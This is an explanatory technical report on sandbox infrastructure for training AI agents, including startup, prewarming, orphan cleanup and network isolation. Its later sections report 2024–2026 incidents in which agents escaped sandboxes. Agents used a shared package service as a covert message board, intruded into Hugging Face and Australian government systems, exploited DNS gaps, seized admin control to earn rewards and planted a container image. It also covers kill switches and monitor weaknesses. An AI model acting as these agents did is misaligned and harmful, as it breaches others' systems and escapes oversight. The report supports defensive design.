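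The first three rows are good evidence for pacing. Retries alone left more than a third of requests without a usable sandbox, while retries and pacing together served all of them. OpenSandbox delivered only 5,552 sandboxes even with pacing, and its server restarted twice. CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from snapshots, delivered 8,943 of 9,843 in its most complete run, on separate machines. Half of those were ready within 33 seconds.

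Sandman's lead over Agent Sandbox is less certain. Each row describes one run, and Yan and colleagues spent more effort tuning their own system. They let Sandman send up to 320 requests per second and Agent Sandbox up to 53. Both systems averaged well below their limits, at 32 and 18 sandboxes per second, so the different limits probably don't explain the whole gap.

Sandman's lead mostly disappeared in repeated runs without network restrictions, where Agent Sandbox used one client program instead of 16. Sandman delivered all the sandboxes in 237 to 282 seconds, and Agent Sandbox took 259 to 301. Sandman still delivered the first half much sooner, in 100 to 104 seconds compared with 241 to 275 for Agent Sandbox.

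Sandman had also needed the same defences. An earlier version with pacing but no retries delivered only 4,087 of the 10,000.

### Downloading only the part of an image that a task reads

The comparison left out image downloads, which often take longer than everything else. In Amazon's tests with images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, the median sandbox took 4.1 seconds to create when the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds when it did not. In another check, nine of 280 tasks got no result because the image download took too much of the 120 seconds allowed for starting the sandbox, a limit that each job can now set for itself.

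DeepSeek cannot keep every image on every machine, because the images and layers that DSec used in one week took up more than 130 TB. Within a single job, the median container image served only three sandboxes. Most of each download would also go unused, since programs in sampled images read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data.

DSec therefore loads images on demand. It stores a list of each image's files on the machine, leaves their contents on a shared file system, and fetches only the parts that programs read. Anything the sandbox writes goes to the machine's own disk, because the shared file system handles many small writes poorly.

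Huang and colleagues tested on-demand loading by starting 8,192 containers on ten machines. All tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when the machines already had every image. The tasks took more than an hour with full downloads. On-demand loading also wrote about 700 GB to each machine's disk, compared with more than 1,600 GB for full downloads.

The drawback of on-demand loading is that some of the download happens while commands run. A test that reads a large library for the first time has to wait for the library to download, and the wait counts towards the command's time limit. Amazon decided against it because it would need additional software on every machine.

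Reflection uses on-demand loading and also prefers to place sandboxes on machines that have used the same image before, which saves downloads. Amazon does the opposite, spreading sandboxes out to avoid a shortage of addresses. The better choice depends on whether downloads or address shortages cause more delay. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not include a measurement of how much downloading Reflection's approach avoids.

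### Starting sandboxes before anyone needs them

A service can also hide the delay by starting sandboxes in advance. These *prewarmed* sandboxes are ready immediately, but each one occupies its full share of CPU and memory while idle and is useful only for tasks with the same image.

Yan and colleagues ran three pairs of training runs to test whether prewarming grading sandboxes is worthwhile. In one run of each pair, the pool kept grading sandboxes ready and could serve 93–96% of gradings immediately. The median wait for a grading sandbox fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. However, these runs reserved on average 2.46 times as many CPU-hours for sandboxes as the other runs, mostly because prewarmed sandboxes sat idle.

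The runs with prewarming reached step 24 in 9.4% less time. But in two of the three pairs, most of this lead came from a first step that was about 400 seconds shorter, far more than prewarming could have saved. Over the remaining steps, the runs with prewarming averaged 8.7 seconds less per step, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds less to 21.0 seconds more.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from prewarming. Waiting for grading sandboxes took 6% of the time between model updates without prewarming and 2% with it. Prewarming could therefore be expected to save at most around 4%, or 6 seconds per step, but with three pairs the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 39 seconds or more.

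Even a 4% gain might not pay for itself. If sandboxes normally cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, as Amazon estimates for three of its campaigns, reserving 2.46 times as much adds a cost equal to roughly 2.5–6% of the GPU bill. Removing unused sandboxes sooner would reduce that cost. The pool in these runs kept them for 35 minutes after the last request for their image. When Yan and colleagues replayed the recorded requests with a five-minute limit, the pool still served about 95–98% of requests immediately, with half the idle time. Amazon leaves prewarming off by default.

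Agent Sandbox's developers report a similar result. In their test of ten tasks with eight rollouts each, preparing a sandbox for every rollout reduced the longest waits from 9 seconds to 6 but barely changed the total time.

Agent Sandbox normally prepares fewer sandboxes than there are rollouts, because not all rollouts run at once. For each image, it starts

number of prewarmed sandboxes = C × n / N

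where C is the number of rollouts that may run at once, n the number that need this image, and N the total. It rounds the result and keeps at least one sandbox per image. If 40 of 100 rollouts may run at once and eight need the same image, it prepares three sandboxes instead of eight. A training program that knows its next batch can also have the sandboxes for it start while the current batch is running.

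Prewarming can also overload a cluster. In Agent Sandbox versions up to 0.5.3, several workers could act on an out-of-date count of existing sandboxes, create too many, delete the surplus and start again. One run with a target of 8,000 reached about 17,000. The developers have fixed the bug and added a *circuit breaker*, which by default shuts down a run that exceeds 1.5 times its target number of live sandboxes.

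### Pausing sandboxes between turns or during preemption

When another job takes a training run's GPUs, DSec can pause the run's sandboxes, but only if the training program requests it. To shorten the delay when a container resumes, DSec starts reading the container's memory back from disk before letting its processes continue.

Agent Sandbox offers something similar on Google's Kubernetes service. It saves a sandbox's memory and files, deletes the running pod and later restores them in a new pod. A suspended sandbox no longer counts towards the run's cap on live sandboxes, so a run that suspends 10,000 can start another 10,000. A request to resume a sandbox fails if there is no free place under the cap, so a training program that fills every freed place may be unable to resume its older rollouts.

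Restoring a snapshot also restores any fault in it, so the guide recommends replacing a sandbox that has stopped responding. A command that was running when the sandbox was paused continues with whatever remains of its time limit. Snapshots stay in storage after the sandbox is gone unless the program deletes them.

### How a cancelled request leaves a sandbox behind

A training program may abandon a sandbox request because it takes too long or the rollout is no longer needed. If the API server has already accepted the request, the cluster still creates the sandbox. This orphaned sandbox runs unused but takes up as much capacity as one in use. If the program tries again, the cluster creates a second sandbox.

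In one of Amazon's stress tests, jobs created 13,516 sandboxes for rollouts, but the program in charge deleted only 7,612. The other 5,904 remained until the jobs ended and Kubernetes removed them. Agents could have been using at most 1,723 of these, so at least 4,181 were surplus. At Sandman's standard size, 4,181 sandboxes would reserve nearly 33 TiB of memory. The problem wasted up to 1,347 GPU-hours.

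Yan and colleagues identified three ways this can happen and changed Sandman to handle each.

| What goes wrong | What Sandman does now |
|---|---|
| The caller gives up while the cluster is creating the sandbox | The provider waits for the creation to finish. It then deletes the sandbox, or the pool keeps it for another rollout |
| The API server returns an error although it has stored the request | The provider looks for a sandbox with the requested name and deletes it if it carries the right identifier |
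| A deletion fails, or its confirmation gets lost | The provider repeats the deletion until the API server confirms it |

The identifier in the second case is a code that the provider attaches to each request. Without it, the provider could delete someone else's sandbox with the same name. When Yan and colleagues tested a version that deleted the named sandbox after any error, it removed the other owner's sandbox in all 40 trials with conflicting names.

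*Ownership* is a backup for all three cases. Each sandbox's Kubernetes record lists the training job's pod as its owner, and Kubernetes deletes the sandbox when that pod disappears. In one check, this took about 11 seconds. Ownership does not remove orphans while the job is still running, so the stress test could accumulate thousands of them.

The current design left no orphans in 1,000 trials against a simulated API server and 25 on a real cluster. Yan and colleagues also started 300 sandboxes on each system and cancelled requests at random moments during the first ten seconds. Sandman and Agent Sandbox left no orphans, while OpenSandbox left 191 after 215 cancellations. Sandman still loses its record of unfinished deletions if the provider stops. It also does not regularly search for sandboxes without an owner, so it could miss an orphan that arises in some other way.

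### Time limits and searches for orphans

A *time-to-live* limit removes orphaned sandboxes, whatever orphaned them. The service deletes a sandbox when it reaches the limit, without needing a request. In DSec, the program on each machine handles the deletion, so it works even if the training job has crashed.

A longer limit lets more orphans build up. If a service starts 20 sandboxes per second and orphans 1% of them, a ten-minute limit allows about 120 orphans at a time and a four-hour limit about 2,880. OpenSandbox's default is ten minutes, but Yan and colleagues set it to four hours for their test, so the 191 orphans would normally have disappeared much sooner.

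A limit on total lifetime must exceed the longest rollout, which can take hours. A limit on idle time can be shorter, but it must exceed the longest wait between commands. If the model sometimes takes six minutes to write its next action, a five-minute idle limit will delete sandboxes that are still in use.

Agent Sandbox labels everything it creates with the run's identifier. A run that ends normally deletes its own sandboxes, but it can't do this if its machine fails or the kernel kills it. A separate cleanup program can then remove everything from runs that are no longer on a list of active runs. By default, it skips anything less than five minutes old so it doesn't delete anything from a run that has just started.

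### Limits that some requests bypassed

Sandman's limits apply to each training job separately. Amazon had at most 27 runs going at once in its campaigns, and at the default rate of 20 requests per second each, they could send 540 per second in total. If a job does not use the pool, each of its workers has its own token bucket, so the total can be higher.

Workers can also exceed the pool's cap on live sandboxes. After some pool errors, they request sandboxes directly, which bypasses both the cap and the pool's token bucket. This keeps training going if the pool breaks, but the pool also returns an error when it is full, so workers can go on creating sandboxes past the cap. In one case, a separate safety program had to delete the job. Yan and colleagues have not fixed this. Workers could avoid the problem by bypassing the pool only when it is broken and waiting when it is full.

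A budget that limits all jobs together must be enforced by a service that every request passes through. The final capacity checks at DeepSeek and Reflection work this way. They keep machines and clusters from holding too many sandboxes but do not limit how fast requests arrive, so shared services still need their own rate limits.

In Amazon's four campaigns, failures in starting and reaching sandboxes wasted at most 473 of about 21,400 GPU-hours, or 2.2%. Much larger losses occurred outside the campaigns, in the stress test, the unpaced evaluation and an attempt to extend the largest campaign. These estimates cover only the incidents for which Amazon recorded GPU time.

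## Rollouts that reached other systems, and how networks were closed, 2024 to 2026

Quotas, time limits and request limits do little to keep an agent out of other organisations' systems, because a network connection uses almost no resources. Between 2024 and 2026, agents got past their sandbox boundaries several times. Some cases happened during training, which reinforces whatever earns a reward, and others during *evaluation*, when developers test a model without updating it.

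| When | Model | Stage | What agents reached | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Evaluation | The program that manages containers on the host | A misconfigured host machine |
| 2025 | Alibaba's ROME | Training | Outside addresses | Rules on outbound traffic |
| May to July 2026 | OpenAI research models | Training, then evaluation | One another and the internet | A package service shared by all sandboxes |
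| June 2026 | An experimental OpenAI model | Training | An Australian government data portal | The portal's own access controls |
| July 2026 | Two OpenAI models | Evaluation | Hugging Face's servers | The package service again, after a repair |
| September 20, 2026 | An OpenAI research model | Training | A public chatbot | The filter on name lookups |

### Two early cases

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a harmless case that involved only the evaluation's own machines. The model had to break into a practice server, but the server's container had failed to start. A misconfiguration let the model reach the program that managed the host's containers. The model started a new copy of the server and got the answer from that.

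*Let It Flow* describes cryptocurrency mining that happened while Alibaba was training ROME, its agent model. An agent also opened a connection from a training server to an outside address. Such a connection can carry commands back in, and rules that block only incoming connections do not stop it. Alibaba's cloud firewall issued alerts, and the developers at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They found the cause by matching the alert times with rollout records.

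### How a package service became a message board

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident begins with two broken training tasks. On May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet that its sandbox could not reach. The agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. It failed, but left a file there. On May 12 an agent in another run was missing a file and left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

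OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the package service that let them write files as well as download packages, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the package service also had its own internet connection, which it needed to fetch packages. By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests through the service to outside addresses. They shared the discovery on the message board, which helped other agents whose sandboxes had no internet access.

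In late June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down.

A limit on each sandbox's requests might have prevented the outage, but it would have done little about the message board, because a short note takes only one small request.

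### Hugging Face

OpenAI rebuilt the package service, which erased the notes. The company stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential and blocked the kinds of requests it knew agents had misused. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had internet access again and a new message board in a part of the service that the repair had not covered.

Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold solutions to their evaluation tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the unsanctioned channel, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 19, OpenAI received the alert that led to its investigation, and it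 connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents' budgets contributed to this. OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to measure the most the models could do. The more tokens an agent could use, the more likely it was to join the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board.

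Earlier training probably contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to set a post on a practice website to a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

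### Australian government websites

The Australian cases happened in June, but OpenAI discovered them only in August, when it reviewed older activity. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. The most serious case involved a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. A model researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions got past the portal's public interface, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

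Agents also used the websites of three other public bodies. On one site, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. On another, they tried and failed to bypass access controls. The data they downloaded there appears to have been public anyway.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the four cases in "internal training and evaluation" without specifying which occurred in training and which in evaluation. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the Medicare breach happened during training.

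This case differs from the others because the task was to find published statistics, and visiting a statistics website is a normal way to do that. A rule that allowed connections to the site would also have allowed the intrusion.

### The run of September 20

After July, OpenAI moved its most capable models to a stored copy of the web. On September 20, a model in training had to identify the writer of a blog post from clues. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the search tool returned unrelated results and the model's direct requests to other search engines failed. The model then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, found the test's questions and grading program in the stored copy, and searched them for the answer.

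When that failed too, the agent tested its network access. The web proxy blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but there was a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns names such as "example.org" into numerical addresses. The agent used this gap to send questions to the chatbot. In four of them, it asked how to get wider access to the web.

OpenAI said its reward signal had already penalised this behaviour correctly. A penalty comes only after a rollout ends, so it cannot undo what an agent has already done to an outside system. It also makes the behaviour less likely without ruling it out.

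### One service that connects every sandbox

OpenAI's sandboxes were separate from one another, and many had no direct internet access. The package service undermined both restrictions. A sandbox can reach more than the addresses on its own list:

reach = A ∪ F(A)

Here A is the set of addresses the sandbox may contact, and F(A) is everything an agent can get the programs at those addresses to contact on its behalf. If A contains only a package service that can forward requests to the internet, the sandbox can reach the internet through that service.

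A shared service that agents can read from and write to also connects their sandboxes to one another. If 1,200 sandboxes use one such service, any two of them can exchange messages through it, even if a firewall blocks all direct traffic between them. This breaks the condition that no two attempts may write to the same place.

During the July evaluations, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the package service's cache with one it controlled. Any sandbox that later started from that image would have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

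Changes to a shared service also remain after a sandbox is gone, so starting every rollout in a fresh sandbox does not remove them. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used it to regain administrator control.

The package service weakened OpenAI's other defences. On July 9, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI enforced its outbound rules outside that machine, so they still blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package service, which the rules allowed it to contact.

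### Blocking outbound traffic by default

The usual way to close a sandbox's network is to block all outbound traffic except to an *allowlist*, a short list of permitted destinations. If someone forgets an entry, a task breaks and a developer notices. The alternative is to allow everything except known dangerous addresses, but then a forgotten address stays reachable and no task breaks to reveal the mistake.

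Allowlists work best when they are set for each task, because few tasks need the same destinations. DeepSeek's DSec accepts network rules with each sandbox request, so a Python task can be limited to the Python package index. A single list for the whole cluster would let every sandbox reach every destination that any task needs.

An allowlist limits where an agent can connect but not what it does there. Many public sites accept uploads as well as downloads, so an agent that can reach one of them can also send data out. A proxy can also restrict the kind of request, for example by letting agents download named packages and refusing everything else.

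The September run showed that name lookups need their own rules, because each lookup sends a message out of the sandbox and an outside server may answer it. OpenAI responded by limiting lookups to approved names and record types, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

The rules should also block the cloud metadata address, as Sandman's do.

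The agent must not be able to change the rules, even when its commands run as root. Sandman keeps its rules out of the agent's reach, but rules enforced on another machine, such as a network gateway, are safer because they remain in place even if the agent takes over its host.

OpenAI now uses two layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of containing a gap, the chance that both had one would be 0.01%. But the layers are not independent if both make an exception for the same service, because a single flaw in that service opens a gap in both.

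Closing the network makes some rewards wrong, because the tests for some tasks need the internet and fail without it even when the patch is correct. Developers need to find these tasks before training and either supply the missing resources locally or leave the tasks out. An agent that cannot finish its task because a file is missing also has a reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, as the agents in May did.

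### A package mirror without internet access

Most coding tasks need packages, so the package service usually has to stay in some form. It becomes much safer if the program that downloads packages from the internet is separate from the one that serves them to sandboxes:

1. A downloader that no sandbox can contact fetches an agreed list of packages and checks each file's hash.
2. It copies the files to a mirror.
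3. The mirror serves the files to the sandboxes. It has no internet connection and accepts no uploads, and sandboxes cannot create accounts, folders or files on it.

If an agent asks for a package that the mirror does not have, it should get a clear error. The system can record the request for a person to review, as long as no other sandbox can read the record. With a mirror, agents can install only what somebody chose in advance. A service that fetches packages on demand is more convenient, but it needs internet access, and agents choose what it fetches.

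Separate mirrors for different runs would limit the damage from a flaw, since agents in one run could not use the mirror to reach agents in another, but separate mirrors take more storage and maintenance. A reasonable compromise might be one mirror for ordinary coding tasks and another for security tasks, in which agents are supposed to practise attacks.

OpenAI's July repair shows why the mirror should permit only necessary requests. The rebuilt package service blocked known misuse, but agents found another way to misuse it within about a day of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI eventually removed the service from its research sandboxes.

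### Checking that the rules work

Labels and configuration files record intended network restrictions, which may not be in force. Yan and colleagues found six Sandman sandboxes that were labelled as blocking outbound traffic but could still reach the internet. Similarly, a Kubernetes network policy has no effect if the cluster's network software does not enforce policies.

The reliable check is to try some connections from inside the sandbox before the agent starts.

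| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to an outside server by name | Fails |
| Connect to the same server by numerical address | Fails |
| Look up a name that is not on the allowlist | Fails |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Fails |
| Contact another sandbox | Fails |
| Download a file from the package mirror | Succeeds |

The last test is necessary because a sandbox with a broken network would pass all the others. If any result is wrong, the system should not start the rollout. Many firewalls drop blocked traffic without replying, so each blocked connection fails only when the test times out. With a two-second timeout, the first five tests could take ten seconds in sequence but about two in parallel.

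One check at the start of a training run is not enough, because other people keep changing the cluster. According to OpenAI's technical report, gaps often come from several small changes, made over days or weeks, that seem unrelated to security.

Such tests also find only the routes that somebody thought of, so OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of its research systems, with access to the code and configuration. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some escaped from microVMs, and some exchanged messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and other projects, which should also help other developers who rely on them.

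### OpenAI's layers since October 2026

OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on October 1 and announced on October 23 that this training, and most evaluation, would have no live internet access. Diario TI lists the safeguards around each run: restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, a network divided into sections, and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity.

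These machines still have some connections to outside networks. After July, OpenAI kept a few shared services for collecting measurements, storing logs and checking identities. Like the package service, they had some internet access. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

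OpenAI has since patched them and tightened the network rules. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI reported that the attacking agents found no internet route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than saying they found no route at all, and it depends on the monitors working.

Cutting every connection would be safer but would make work much harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. An OpenAI security engineer said in September that thousands of researchers build and change training environments, which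 need many different tools and resources.

### A stored web or the real one

OpenAI's agents now search and browse a large indexed collection of saved web pages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, they keep their browsers and computer-use tools but cannot contact live sites.

When agents read web pages from a stored copy, nobody outside receives anything. A proxy that fetches live pages sends the site's operator text that the agent chose, even if the request only reads a page. OpenAI's earlier web cache could fetch live pages, and in May agents used it to create repositories and run a small program on Hugging Face.

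A stored copy can also make training fairer. Eight attempts at the same question all use the same pages, so their rewards do not depend on whether a site changed or went down between attempts. Developers can repeat a run months later with the same material, and thousands of rollouts cannot overload somebody's website.

Training on saved pages is still considerably less realistic than training on live sites, which have logins, forms, errors and prices that change while the agent is deciding. OpenAI sells agents that browse the web and use applications for people, so skills that work only on saved pages are less useful to it. Simulated applications can reproduce some features of live sites, but someone has to build them, and an agent may learn habits that work only in the simulation.

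Missing pages are probably a more serious problem than outdated ones. In September the agent looked for another route after its search tool returned nothing useful. Developers could reduce this by checking that the stored pages are enough to answer each question, as Amazon checks that each task's known correct patch passes. They also have to remove answers from the collection, because the September agent found BrowseComp's questions and grading program there.

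The case for using stored pages in training seems strong. If one rollout in a million harmed an outside system, a platform that started 3 million sandboxes a day, as one section of DSec does, would have about three such cases daily. The people affected never agreed to take part, and OpenAI did not notice the July and June intrusions for days and weeks respectively. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

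Live access is easier to justify in a small evaluation of a finished model, where people can watch the rollouts and the model's normal safeguards are on. But Anthropic has turned off live web access for its internal evaluations too, according to TechCentral.ie.

### Stopping a run from outside

OpenAI's monitoring system detected the September agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

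By comparison, the UK government's AI Security Institute contained a similar problem in about an hour. In July, an OpenAI model it was evaluating began using real outside accounts and services. The institute stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines, according to OpenAI's account of evaluations by other organisations.

An agent that takes a turn every 20 seconds could take 450 turns in two and a half hours.

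In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any research job that uses its models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job gets an identification number from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved *safety case*, a written argument that it is safe to run.
2. Whenever the job needs text from a model, it sends this number to the *inference engine*, the program that runs the model.
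3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses to generate any more text for it.

The refusal does not depend on the training job's own code. Thousands of researchers write and change that code, and a stop function in it may be missing, outdated or broken. The inference engines are fewer and more uniform, so OpenAI can put the check in one place and test it.

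The longest delay between a stop order and the last model output is 35 seconds. The engines receive too many requests to check each one with Control Room, so they store recent permissions for a short time, and a stored permission can stay valid after a stop order. An agent that takes one turn every 20 seconds might take one or two more turns during the delay. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

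If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, because otherwise an attacker or an accident that disabled Control Room would also make it impossible to stop jobs. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule covered research on the most advanced models from the start, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

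If Control Room were unavailable for an hour, every rollout would wait for its next action while its sandbox stayed in memory. The sandbox service would have to suspend its idle limits to avoid deleting all the waiting sandboxes.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job stopped by Control Room may continue without model output. A script that an agent started in its sandbox, or a program it placed on someone else's server, could keep sending requests. A complete stop therefore also has to cut the sandboxes' network connections and freeze their processes. Freezing is better than deleting at first because investigators need the evidence.

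Control Room makes a stop quick to carry out, but a person or a monitor with the authority to do so must first order it, and the 35 seconds are counted from that order. Much of September's delay came earlier, while staff were deciding what to do. In August, OpenAI had set a rule that after the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It was also planning systems that stop evaluations if nobody responds.

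### Why OpenAI adds monitoring, and what it costs

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that developers should never assume any single control is "fully robust". Its sandboxes had failed because of flaws that nobody knew about, and a firewall cannot distinguish a legitimate request to a statistics website from the start of an intrusion. A *monitor*, another model that reads what the agent writes and does, may detect the difference.

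OpenAI's monitors read the agent's commands and its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs before July, but not the evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its detection methods. The September run is better evidence, because the monitor caught a new method within 15 minutes while the run was in progress.

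Monitoring has also proved useful outside training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff used a model built for very long tasks and saw it fail in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it to a limited group, the company added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps may be dangerous in combination.

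Monitors can also fail. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A monitor acts only after an agent has started to act, whereas a working firewall prevents the connection. Using both makes sense because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

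OpenAI has said that it is using significantly more computing power for monitoring, but has not published how much. The amount depends heavily on how often the monitor reads a rollout. Late in one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the average rollout had 83 turns and 90,900 tokens. Assuming turns of equal length, a monitor would have to read the following amounts.

| When the monitor reads the full history | Tokens read per rollout |
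|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 90,900 |
| Every ten turns, and at the end | About 485,000 |
| After every turn | About 3.8 million |

Reading the transcript only at the end of a rollout takes little compute but is too late to stop anything. Reading it after every turn takes 42 times as many tokens, although a monitor that stores its earlier computation can avoid most of the repetition by processing only the new text. A smaller monitor would also take less compute, but it may miss what a more capable agent is doing.

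False alarms also delay runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one rollout in 10,000. A campaign the size of Amazon's largest, with 720,332 rollouts in 83 hours, would then produce about 72 false alarms, or one every 69 minutes. If each alarm paused its run for 30 minutes for investigation, the delays would total 36 hours. Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce the interruptions but let more real cases through. OpenAI has not published how often its monitors raise false alarms or how often those alarms have stopped a run.
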